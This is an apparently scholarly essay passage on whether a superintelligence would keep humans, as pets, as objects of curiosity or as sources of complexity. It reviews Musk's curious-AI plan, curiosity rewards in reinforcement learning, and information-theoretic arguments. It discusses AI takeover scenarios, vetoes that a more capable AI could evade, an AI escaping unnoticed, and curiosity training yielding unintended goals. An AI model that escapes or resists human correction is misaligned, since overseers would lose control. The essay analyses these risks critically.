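### The case for comfort

A defender of the pet's life could go further than Luck does. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a kind superintelligence could presumably cure. Someone might reasonably choose several hundred healthy years without a vote over forty more years with one. Those years could include friendship, children, difficult work and learning instead of sedated contentment, so the objection about the prisoner who learns to like his cell does not apply.

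People already make smaller bargains of this kind. Millions of Indians have left a democracy to work in Gulf monarchies where they are unlikely ever to have a vote, because the pay is better. It is easy to exaggerate what they give up, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the vast majority of citizens do not control their state in any meaningful way.

Some philosophers would deny that kept people lost any freedom. Berlin saw no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule, and in the eighteenth century William Paley held that an absolute government could be as free as the purest democracy. Critics of Pettit add that if the mere capacity to interfere is domination, then a gentle giant dominates all his neighbours and a devoted nurse dominates her patients. Republican theorists usually answer that the law would punish the giant or the nurse for abusing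 that capacity. No police could punish a superintelligence, so the comparison does little to show that it would not dominate the people it kept.

The assumption that the AI stays kind weakens one of Sparrow's points more than he admits. Pettit's eyeball test depends on whether people have *good reason* for fear, and people who knew the AI would never harm them would have none. They might still have reason for deference, and some would find that humiliating. That is a real loss, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the spectacular benefit of several centuries of good life, free from disease and early death.

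Outside the thought experiment, nobody could be so sure of the AI's kindness. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which considers giving a superintelligence a limited role in government, treats the argument from good results as the strongest case for AI rule. But judging a ruler by results requires an independent standard and a way to notice when the ruler falls short. A superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. This is a serious problem for the welfare view in practice, because people would give up the power to correct the AI in return for benefits they could not fully check.

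### An AI that never says no

An AI might grant every human request for a thousand years and still be able to refuse the next one. On Berlin's account, the people living under it would be free because all their options are open. Pettit would call them unfree because the AI has what he calls standby control, meaning that they get their way only because it lets them. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination as shaping people's conduct to serve one's own goals, and contrasts this with assistance, which supports people's choices because those choices matter to their own idea of a good life. By that definition, an AI that granted requests for that reason would be assisting people rather than dominating them. Someone who judges lives by welfare would readily accept the arrangement.

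An AI that granted people's requests could still do harm. When people asked for incompatible things, such as an airport in one town and quiet in the next, it would need a rule for choosing between them. Since people would have no control over that rule, the AI would already be governing them. It would also have to help with requests like the attack on the aliens in Luck's example. And the longer people relied on it, the less they could do without it, so a refusal would hurt them more after a thousand years than at the start.

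### A veto that works

If people could vote to halt anything the AI was doing, and it really did halt, this would largely meet Pettit's requirements. He does not expect citizens to make every decision, but they must be able to challenge the decisions others make, and they must share that control equally. If only a small committee held the veto, people would be subject to the committee instead of the AI, or perhaps to both. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's word "antipower" for people's ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs them.

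Making the veto enforceable is the hard part. *Cognitive Comparability* argues that a formal override is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. It compares this with central banks, where legislators can check inflation against the target, question the governor and change the bank's mandate. If one of these checks fails, the others may still work. With a superintelligence they would tend to fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge the AI's performance. People would also have to survive using the veto, and if the AI ran every farm and hospital, switching it off might kill them.

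An AI might respect a veto it could evade, much as the Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC as soon as he had dealt with a military crisis, sixteen days after his appointment. But the people around Cincinnatus expected him to step down and could make trouble for him if he didn't. A veto that a superintelligence obeyed only by choice would depend on its goodwill, so Sparrow's objection would apply again. To meet that objection, the veto has to work even when the AI opposes it, and nobody has shown how to build such a veto for a system much more capable than its overseers.

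On the welfare view, the value of a veto depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it always knew what was good for people, they could only harm themselves by overruling it. But a kind AI could still make mistakes, just as a loving owner who doesn't know that chocolate is poisonous to dogs can kill one with a treat. A superintelligence would know about the poison but might misjudge what people care about, so there would still be reason to want a veto as insurance. People with a working veto would no longer be pets in any ordinary sense, though, because pets can't overrule their owners.

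### Which parts of the comparison matter

Sparrow's argument does not depend on most of what makes a pet's life unattractive. Breeding and confinement can make animals miserable, which matters a great deal on the welfare view, but an AI could do without both. People might live where they liked and have children with whomever they liked, and Sparrow would still call them unfree. Pettit makes the point with a horse whose rider lets it wander where it pleases but still holds the reins.

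People's inability to leave matters more. Pettit counts divorce laws as a protection against domination, and he includes changing jobs among the basic liberties. In his early work, the political theorist Frank Lovett held that one party dominates another only if leaving would be hard. If people could easily move somewhere the AI could not reach, it would have little power over them. On a planet with one superintelligence, there may be no such place. If there were several superintelligences, people could move between them, which might improve their treatment. But they would be like the workers whom nineteenth-century labour republicans described, who could leave any particular boss but had to work for one to live.

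The argument depends most on people having no say. In his early work, Lovett thought public, reliably enforced rules could reduce domination without democracy. On this view, an AI bound by a published code that other AIs enforced would dominate people less than one that did as it pleased, even if people had no say. But Lovett accepted that even apartheid might then have ceased to be domination if officials had followed its rules strictly, though it would still have been oppressive. Rules can improve the lives of those they protect without giving them any standing, as with the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, in force since 2012.

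## Humans as objects of curiosity

An AI might keep people because it wanted to see what they would do next, even if it didn't like them the way an owner likes a dog. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a curious superintelligence would be the safest kind to build. He founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so he is more able than most people to try the idea.

### Musk's argument since 2023

In April 2023 Musk told Fox News that he was planning a "maximum truth-seeking AI" (later reported by Dezeen). In July he announced xAI, whose mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Two days later he explained why he thought this was safe, saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent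 A.I*). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than people.

Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with a morality. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) records Musk's two reasons. The first is that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The second is the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil double in Nintendo's Mario games. This is the idea that a system that has learned what good behaviour is has also learned what its opposite is, and that a small disturbance might flip it from one to the other.

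Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it should want intelligence to spread and last. It should want many kinds of mind as well as many minds, since identical robots add little. It should also be curious about where humanity will go. In his view, killing everyone would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose the information associated with humanity. Musk said these were only probabilities.

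By then he had stopped expecting people to be in charge. He told Patel that if humans have 1% of the world's intelligence, it is hard to imagine them controlling the rest. In Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish report of another interview, he says that people could lose control completely within ten years and that nobody should press a stop button even if one existed. He also told the biographer Walter Isaacson, half joking, that if the world is a simulation, people should be a little less boring so that whoever runs it doesn't lose interest, according to Ekonomist's *Eğer bir simülasyondaysak*.

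SpaceX now owns xAI, but the mission has survived. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow* reports that the prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 share sale contains the same phrase about the true nature of the universe. But in its safety documents, xAI relies on other methods. In the framework it updated in December 2025, xAI (2025) said it trained models to be honest and to have "values conducive to controllability", such as obeying some instructions ahead of others. Although xAI's founder expects truth-seeking to keep people alive, the framework sets a low bar for honesty. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

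In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI" and addresses loss of control through human oversight, training against deception and flattery, and tests in closed environments. Curiosity does not appear in either framework's plans for preventing loss of control. Musk and xAI may not disagree, since the frameworks mostly concern present models and Musk is talking about much later ones. But they don't explain how a model trained to obey would become one that protects people because it finds them interesting.

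### The chimpanzee comparison

Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but have not helped chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected areas for them.

This is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the western subspecies had declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014. Hunting and deforestation caused much of this decline, and the people responsible were not especially curious about chimpanzees. Musk could fairly reply that he is proposing a curious AI, which would be more like a primatologist than a logging company.

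People curious about chimpanzees have treated them both well and badly. Jane Goodall began watching wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960 and became their best-known defender. American laboratories infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV, and the US space programme launched one called Ham on a rocket in 1961. In 2011 an expert panel of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, partly because other methods could replace it. In 2015 the National Institutes of Health decided to retire its last chimpanzees to sanctuaries.

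The substitutes ended the research on chimpanzees. Laboratories usually kill mice when a study is over, but the chimpanzees went to sanctuaries because enough people cared about them. The protected areas in Africa exist for much the same reason. Close study may have helped to produce that concern, as it seems to have done with Goodall, but she was already fond of animals when she arrived. An AI that studied humans out of curiosity might have no such fondness to begin with.

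### Two ways to reward curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game. When these rewards are rare, researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which depends on what the agent has learned or failed to predict. In machine learning, "curiosity" usually refers to this kind of intrinsic reward.

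The simplest intrinsic reward is for surprise. The agent predicts what it will see next and then receives

r = −log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the probability it had given to what it actually saw. Something it was certain of earns nothing, and the toss of a fair coin earns one bit. Many experiments use the squared distance between prediction and observation instead, which has much the same effect. Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a reward of this kind in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), and their agent got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game.

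The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding prediction error in 1990, but it has an obvious flaw. A coin toss is as surprising the millionth time as the first, although there is nothing left to learn about it. In 1991 he suggested rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead. He later put this in terms of data compression, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008):

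r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and C(p, h) is the number of bits that its compression program p needs to record h. The reward is the number of bits the agent saves by improving the program from p_old to p_new. Both terms use the same h, so the agent isn't penalized when new observations make the record longer.

Suppose an agent has stored the motion of a pendulum as a list of positions that takes up a million bits. It then works out the law of motion and can store the same swings in 10,000 bits. Its reward is the 990,000 bits saved, but it gets this reward only once, because it then has nothing more to learn from the pendulum. It gets no reward for random noise, since no program can shorten the record. On this theory, the most interesting things have patterns that the learner has not found yet but can find.

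### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments and rewarded them only for surprise, measured as prediction error. Many of the agents played unexpectedly well. In many games, dying sends the player back to the start, which an agent already knows and can predict easily. Returning there earns little reward, so the agents learned to stay alive. Two agents playing *Pong* against each other learned to keep the ball going, and their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

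Those results somewhat favor Musk, who also says that a curious mind has to exist and should want its surroundings to stay interesting. The next result is unfavorable to him. The researchers placed an agent in a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end and a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Pathak's method is supposed to ignore changes that the agent doesn't cause, such as leaves moving in the wind, but the agent did cause the channel to change. It could therefore stand still and produce surprising pictures indefinitely. The television drastically slowed learning with both methods tested, although some agents did learn to reach the goal reliably after long enough training.

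In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Nikolay Savinov and colleagues found a similar weakness when they let agents call up random images. They solved this by rewarding an agent only for seeing things that would take many steps to reach from what it remembered. A new random image is one button press away, so it earns the agent little reward.

Burda and colleagues tried a different solution in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their agent had to predict how a fixed, randomly generated neural network would respond to each scene. That response does not depend on chance, so the agent can learn it. The agent did very well at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are hard to find. But once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suspected that dangerous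 situations attracted it because they were hard to stay in and therefore rare in its experience. A system that looked after people and was attracted to such situations might take an interest in wars and famines.

Rewarding progress avoids the television problem more directly. For *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020), Kuno Kim and colleagues put a curious agent in a virtual room with several figures. Some stood still or repeated the same movement, others moved at random, and others behaved in lifelike ways, such as chasing. Agents rewarded for surprise tended to watch the random figures, while those rewarded for progress paid more attention to the lifelike ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) refined the method by adding a second network that estimates how wrong the agent would have been before its latest round of learning. The agent's reward is the difference between that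 estimate and its current error. In a maze with added noise, agents trained this way explored more than those trained with rival methods.

### How long people would stay interesting

An AI that sought surprise would soon find a better source of it than people. A small screen of 10,000 random black or white dots provides 10,000 bits of surprise every time it changes. Christophe Coupé and colleagues calculated in 2019 that speech in 17 languages conveys about 39 bits a second. A speaker's face and movements add more, but the screen could also be larger. Alexander made this objection in 2023, warning that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something very boring would satisfy the definition better than humans do.

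But Musk talks about understanding, and watching more static doesn't help anyone understand it. His proposal is much closer to Schmidhuber's second reward, under which noise is dull and a rock soon becomes dull. People have many patterns that are hard to find, and Kim's experiment suggests that a progress-seeking agent pays attention to things that behave as if they were alive. That experiment used a simple agent and very simple figures, though.

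Interest of this kind declines as the AI learns. For any fixed record of human life, the AI's total reward cannot exceed the difference in length between its first description of the record and the shortest possible one. Alexander makes the same point with laboratory rats. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. Schmidhuber has predicted that advanced AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins, at least until they understand them.

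People would keep adding to the record, however, and the interest might fade slowly. Language models give a rough idea of the rate. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that a model's average prediction error after reading D words or word fragments is roughly

L(D) = E + B / D^0.28,

leaving out a term for the size of the model. E is the part of the text that stays unpredictable however much the model reads, and B is a constant. Schmidhuber's reward counts the saving over everything read so far, so each extra word earns about D times the slope of this curve, which is 0.28 × B / D^0.28. That falls by about half each time the amount of reading grows tenfold. After a thousandfold increase, a new word would still earn about a seventh of what it did before.

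Predicting text is a poor proxy for understanding humanity, and a superintelligence might learn much faster than this formula implies. Still, the calculation suggests that an AI would lose interest in people more gradually than in Alexander's example. Rat researchers need their laboratory space for the next study, but an AI with a whole solar system could keep watching people even if it learned only a little from them, as long as no other use of Earth would teach it more.

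### More interesting than what?

Musk mostly compares people with rocks. He told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" next to Earth, and Patel answered that humans are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He argues that an AI that maximised interestingness would compare humanity with everything else it could make, and that if robots were dull because they were all the same, it could vary them.

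Yudkowsky and Soares apply their substitution objection to curiosity in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of their book's companion. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people. Even if they are, he suspects that an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years would start to find lizard-people more interesting.

Part of Musk's answer holds up well. A curious AI would want to study more than the most interesting thing in the universe, just as a museum with a dinosaur skeleton still collects beetles. If the AI values variety, even a little extra knowledge could eventually justify what it would give up to keep people. Musk made this argument when he asked how many extra solar cells an AI would get by eliminating humanity.

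Musk doesn't mention that humans are, as far as anyone knows, the only technological species that has evolved without help. A superintelligence could design stranger minds, but it would learn less from them about what evolution produces, because they would be its own work. If it wanted to know how common intelligent life is, or how such life usually behaves, humans would be its only natural example. This gives it a reason to prefer existing humans to improved ones, which the pet proposal does not.

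An AI could learn a great deal about human origins from fossils, genomes and written history without keeping anyone alive. Humans who know a superintelligence is watching would also be less natural examples of their species than their ancestors were.

### Experiments, simulations and records

An AI could find people interesting and still treat them terribly. Alexander's example is the fruit fly, which interests a lot of researchers and seldom benefits from their attention. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. If the most complex thing about humans turned out to be how fingerprints form, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

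A defender of Musk could answer that experiments often spoil the thing being studied. At Gombe, Goodall attracted chimpanzees with bananas, and critics later argued that the feeding had made them more aggressive. An AI that wanted to know how a civilisation develops by itself would have to leave it alone. The astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that this might be why nobody has heard from aliens, who could be treating Earth as a nature reserve. An AI with this aim would have no reason to torture people, but it would also have no reason to cure their diseases or stop their wars, because that would be interference. But it would also have some questions that only experiments could answer.

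The AI might not need living people. Alexander expects it would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they are inconvenient, and run simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Most of the simulated people would be crude, like the citizens of the game *SimCity*, who are little more than preferences about traffic. The AI would then lose interest and take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He is partly joking, but this order of events is plausible for an AI that cares about general principles.

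The idea that a simulation could replace humans is less plausible for an AI that cares about what actually happens. A simulation contains only what its designer knew to include, and small errors in the starting point can grow until the simulated history no longer resembles the real one. To find out where this particular humanity goes, the AI has to let it continue. Musk's question about where humanity will go is therefore his best reply to the idea that simulations or archives could replace humans. Mowshowitz points out that the easiest way to answer the question is to ensure that humanity will go "nowhere". An AI that wanted to be right about the future could also make the future simple.

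Yudkowsky and Soares write that even an AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains in something like amber, or store a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living after such an AI takes over, its probes eventually meet aliens who want to buy a copy of the record and run it for their own purposes. The people recreated in this alien zoo could then debate whether everyone had really died.

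A record can't replace a continuing civilisation for an AI that is curious about the future, because it doesn't contain events that haven't happened yet. But a record could reduce the number of people needed. One large island might produce enough new history to satisfy an observer, especially if keeping more people meant giving up most of Earth's surface during the AI's early growth. Archaeologists similarly often leave part of a site undisturbed for later researchers while builders develop the land around it.

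### Whether anyone could build it

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI curious in the intended way. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would value fascination by default, because it could learn about the world without such a drive, just as chess programs win without feeling determined to. Musk wants to instill curiosity deliberately rather than rely on it arising by default, but he still has to show how this can be done.

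Alexander thinks nobody knows how to train an AI to be curious in the way its developers intend. In his example, developers reward an AI whenever it seems curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test, but it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting each fact is to people. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because nothing would be left for it to learn. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

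When Patel raised a similar worry about training, Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error explodes whatever its designer claims. Testing against reality would help make an AI's physics accurate, but as Patel pointed out, the AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it was doing, and capable scientists have worked for terrible governments. Musk also suggested building tools that trace an AI's mistakes and attempted deceptions to their origin inside the system, and he credited the rival company Anthropic with good work on this. Such tools would help with almost any goal an AI was given, and they are probably a better reason for hope than choosing curiosity as the goal.

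Alexander replied to concerns about the Waluigi effect by saying that training ChatGPT not to praise Hitler had never made it start praising him. He added that if the effect were real, a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities. The first point looks weaker now than it did in 2023. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code made a model hostile on unrelated subjects, which suggests that a model's character can change for the worse quite abruptly. The second point still stands, because nothing about curiosity makes it harder to reverse than kindness.

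Researchers have so far used curiosity in training language models mainly as an aid to other goals. *CDE* (2025), for example, trains a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it mainly for solving them and adding a bonus for unfamiliar lines of reasoning. A model trained this way explores in order to get answers right, so exploration would serve no further purpose if it could already answer correctly.

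Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to try being curious, and if it started cutting people open, the owner could tell it to stop. An AI that was curious from the beginning would have no reason to obey. Musk would presumably reply that a superintelligence will not take orders for long, so developers can only choose what interests it has. If he is right, they would have to define curiosity correctly before the AI was powerful enough to act on it, and could not correct the definition afterwards.

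## Humans as a source of entropy and complexity

Musk's argument works only for an AI with the right kind of curiosity, which developers would have to instil. Two essays on the forum LessWrong try to remove that condition by arguing that people are so complex that a superintelligence would preserve them to learn from them. One, a speculative 2023 post about preserving complexity, argues that this holds for nearly every AI, even a paperclip maximiser. The other, *AI Needs Us?*, argues that it holds for any AI that wants to know as much as possible, and predicts that a superintelligence would want that.

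### The two arguments

The preservation essay has five main premises:

1. Learning is compression, as in Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity. The better an AI compresses its observations, the more accurate its beliefs are.
2. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so almost any AI has a reason to become more intelligent.
3. Simulations don't help, because they only spell out patterns the AI already has. To find new ones, it needs complexity from outside.
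4. That kind of complexity is scarce. Stars and gas planets have little of it, and life on Earth, including human civilisation, is the largest known deposit.
5. Interfering with people spoils what the AI could learn from them.

The author concludes that a superintelligence would secure its own survival, spread into space and leave Earth alone, perhaps without anyone learning it had escaped, though part of it would stay behind to watch. The author compares humanity to Potosí, the Bolivian mountain that supplied the Spanish empire with silver. The comparison is less reassuring than intended, because the Spanish dug out the best of the silver and worked many forced labourers to death doing it.

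The second premise makes the same claim about intelligence that Bostrom and Omohundro make about resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives Bostrom's term for such a goal, "convergent instrumental goal". Intelligence is a plausible example, but an agent can have a reason to learn more without having a reason to learn everything. Most people, for example, turn down some overtime even though money helps with almost any goal.

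*AI Needs Us?* starts from the saying that the map is not the territory, and argues that even a very clever AI's model of humanity will be simpler than humanity itself. It claims that no short description could capture a whole human life (Kolmogorov complexity), that no shortcut could predict what a society will do (computational irreducibility), and that tiny errors would ruin any long forecast (chaos). The AI would therefore have to watch real people to find out what they do. The essay tends not to distinguish these three ideas.

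### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. If a source produces outcome x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H = Σ P(x) log₂ (1/P(x)),

which is the average number of bits needed to record each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because most of its tosses are no surprise.

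Kolmogorov complexity applies to a particular piece of data rather than a source. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short program can print "0" a million times. The first million digits of pi also have low complexity, since they look random but come from a short formula. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

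*AI Needs Us?* suggests that a human life is like a series of coin tosses, and that the only program able to reproduce it might be as long as the life itself. But the part of a life that can't be compressed is noise, which would teach an AI nothing about anyone else. The preservation essay's argument depends on the opposite, because it values people for the patterns an AI could find in them and compress. Human lives presumably contain both patterns and noise, so both works could be partly right, but only the patterns would teach an AI much.

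### Matching humanity's output

An AI that needed only unpredictability could do without people. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares this with the roughly one billion bits a second that arrive through the senses. At 10 bits a second each, 8 billion people would together produce 8 × 10^10 bits a second.

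*A SOI Integrated Quantum Random Number Generator Based on Phase fluctuations* (Raffaelli, Sibson and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip a few millimetres across that turns the quantum noise of a laser into random numbers at gigabit rates. At one gigabit a second, 80 such generators would match humanity's combined output. *High-speed Source-Device-Independent Quantum Random Number Generator on a Chip* (Bertapelle, Avesani and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 20 gigabits a second, so four of these would be enough. *Massively parallel ultrafast random bit generation with a chip-scale laser* (2020) reports that a single laser diode produced, after some processing, 250 terabits a second, which is about 3,000 times humanity's output.

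The figure of 10 bits a second is low because it counts only choices that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where the choice of key counts but the force of the keystroke doesn't. Critics of the estimate say it also leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of the information a person handles. Even if every person produced a billion bits a second, as much as the senses take in, 32,000 of those laser diodes would still match the total.

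Random bits are also interchangeable. *Organized Complexity* (2016) points out that if a program needs a random string, any other random string will do just as well. Being unpredictable therefore wouldn't make people irreplaceable unless they were unpredictable in some way that a laser isn't.

### Separating structure from noise

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which treats random data as trivial. In a simplified version, the depth of a piece of data is the time a computer needs to produce it from a program close to the shortest possible. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program does little more than copy out the list, which is quick. Deep data comes from a short program that takes a long time to run.

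In examples quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett considered a random sequence, a perfect crystal and a gas trivial, but said the human body and the digits of pi contain evidence of "a nontrivial causal history". He proposed depth as a formal measure of an object's value, since anyone who receives a deep object is saved the work of producing it. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), he thought the most likely explanation for organised information like that in DNA is a very long evolutionary process.

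This is good support for the claim that humans are not just another source of noise. Depth also obeys a "slow growth law", which *Feasible Depth* states as follows: no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. A superintelligence could not quickly produce a substitute for the results of four billion years of evolution unless it started with something already deep.

However, an AI could start with a copy. A stored genome is as deep as the one in the living cell, and copying it takes seconds. Depth explains why an AI might want to preserve what evolution produced, but it gives the AI no reason to keep the original.

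A reader of *AI Needs Us?* objected that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so by the same argument an AI that wanted maximal knowledge would build ever larger computers to calculate pi, using human atoms if necessary. The author replied that an AI becomes superintelligent by valuing ever more complex things, so it would prefer studying humanity to computing pi. Bennett's measure of depth doesn't clearly support that preference, since he listed the human body and the digits of pi together.

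A newer measure helps the author. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program P that can run within a time limit, and look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data X once the program has made its predictions. For the best program, the first term measures the structure in the data, called epiplexity, and the second measures the noise. The digits of pi contain little structure by this definition, because an observer that knows the formula needs only a short program, and the digits look random to an observer that doesn't know it.

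Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that are updated in steps. At each step, one of 256 possible rules sets every cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict a row's colours after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models soon had nothing left to learn because the patterns repeat. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving with more computing power.

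Human writing has a lot of structure by this measure. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, and found the most structure in the web text and the least in the images, although structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. So the preservation essay is probably right that humanity is an unusually rich source of patterns. But epiplexity doesn't measure how useful those patterns are, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can extract a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to its later task.

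### What an AI could learn from a simulation

The third premise of the preservation essay is that an AI learns nothing new from simulation. Its example is a chess program playing against itself, which only works out the implications of rules it already has.

Finzi and colleagues use the same example to argue the opposite. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It learned openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces by playing itself, and became good enough to beat any human. All of this followed from the rules, but AlphaZero did not know it beforehand. The essay would be correct about an observer with unlimited computing power, which would see every consequence of the rules at once. A superintelligence would still have limited computing power, so it could learn a lot by working out the consequences of what it knew.

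The premise still holds in a weaker form, because human society, or records of it, might be the only source of some facts. AlphaZero could not have learned which openings are popular in Brazil from any amount of self-play, since this depends on facts about Brazil and not only on the rules of chess. Simulations of people have the same limitation. However, such facts might not be useful to a paperclip maximiser.

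### Irreducibility and the billiard table

Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that a process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to work through every step. Astronomers can easily predict an eclipse centuries ahead without calculating what happens on each day in between. With an irreducible process, finding the state after a million steps requires computing all million. Stephen Wolfram, who developed the idea, thinks that many complex systems in nature are irreducible.

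If human society is irreducible, an AI has no shortcut for predicting it. But the AI could still run the same steps on a faster computer and finish before society does. To rule this out, the argument in *AI Needs Us?* also needs society to be chaotic, meaning extremely sensitive to its starting conditions.

The author's example is billiards, by way of a novella by Iain M. Banks in which a superintelligent machine admits that it can't say where a snooker ball will end up after more than six collisions. The reason is geometrical. A ball that strikes another slightly off its intended point leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and the mistake widens as it travels. If d is the distance to the next collision and r is the radius of a ball, each collision multiplies the error by roughly d/r, so after n collisions an initial error e has grown to

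e × (d/r)^n.

With a ratio of 30, which is realistic for a pool table, seven collisions multiply the error by about 22 billion, so an error the width of an atom grows to about two metres. For each extra collision it predicted, the AI would need about five more bits of information about the starting position.

The physicist Michael Berry found that after six or seven collisions, anyone predicting a billiard ball's path has to allow for the gravity of the people standing around the table, according to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*. *AI Needs Us?* adds that by the 56th collision the forecast would have to include every particle in the universe. The essay seems to have mixed up two calculations, since Gizmodo's figure of about 60 collisions is for a single electron's effect on molecules, not billiard balls. Even so, an AI that could not measure the starting position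 perfectly could not say exactly where the ball would go, however fast it could calculate.

### Forecasts that don't need every detail

An AI might not care exactly where the ball goes. *Prediction* (2010) describes an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. After a few collisions, nobody can predict the path of any one molecule, but a thermometer and a little physics are enough to describe the air as a whole. Life insurers similarly make money by predicting how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

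Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for this kind of simplification in the 256 cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some detail, and checked whether a simpler rule could predict the blocks. They succeeded with 240 of them. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black areas shrink steadily from the edges.

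These results have limits. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that mathematicians had proved irreducible, and the predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it was trivial, amounting to the observation that one particular arrangement of five cells never appears after the start. They could not simplify rule 30 at all. A society is also much more complicated than a row of cells, so their results don't show that history must have a simple large-scale version. But the argument in *AI Needs Us?* depends on irreducibility making a system unpredictable in every respect, and their work does show that it doesn't.

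The author accepts that rough models would be good enough for routine purposes, but argues that small innovations and cultural shifts can upset them. This is a fair point, since nobody could have predicted from statistics about Europe in early 1914 that an assassin in Sarajevo would get a second chance when the archduke's driver took a wrong turn. But such surprises matter to an AI mostly because people are still around to cause them, so it might prefer, as Mowshowitz warned, to make sure humanity went nowhere.

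Decision theory gives some support to this gloomier reading. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds, among other tendencies, a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. All else being equal, that bias counts against leaving an unpredictable civilisation to run by itself.

### What a paperclip maximiser would gain by watching

The preservation essay describes one use for what an AI might learn. A paperclip maximiser spreading through space could meet a superintelligence that wants to make screwdrivers. To have the best chance of winning a conflict, the maximiser should learn every pattern it can beforehand, and human civilisation might contain one that helps, even if the chance is small.

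Decision theorists have a formula for what such knowledge is worth. The value of information is how much better an agent expects its decisions to turn out if it learns something before choosing. If a is an action, s is what the agent might observe, and U measures how well it achieves its goal, then

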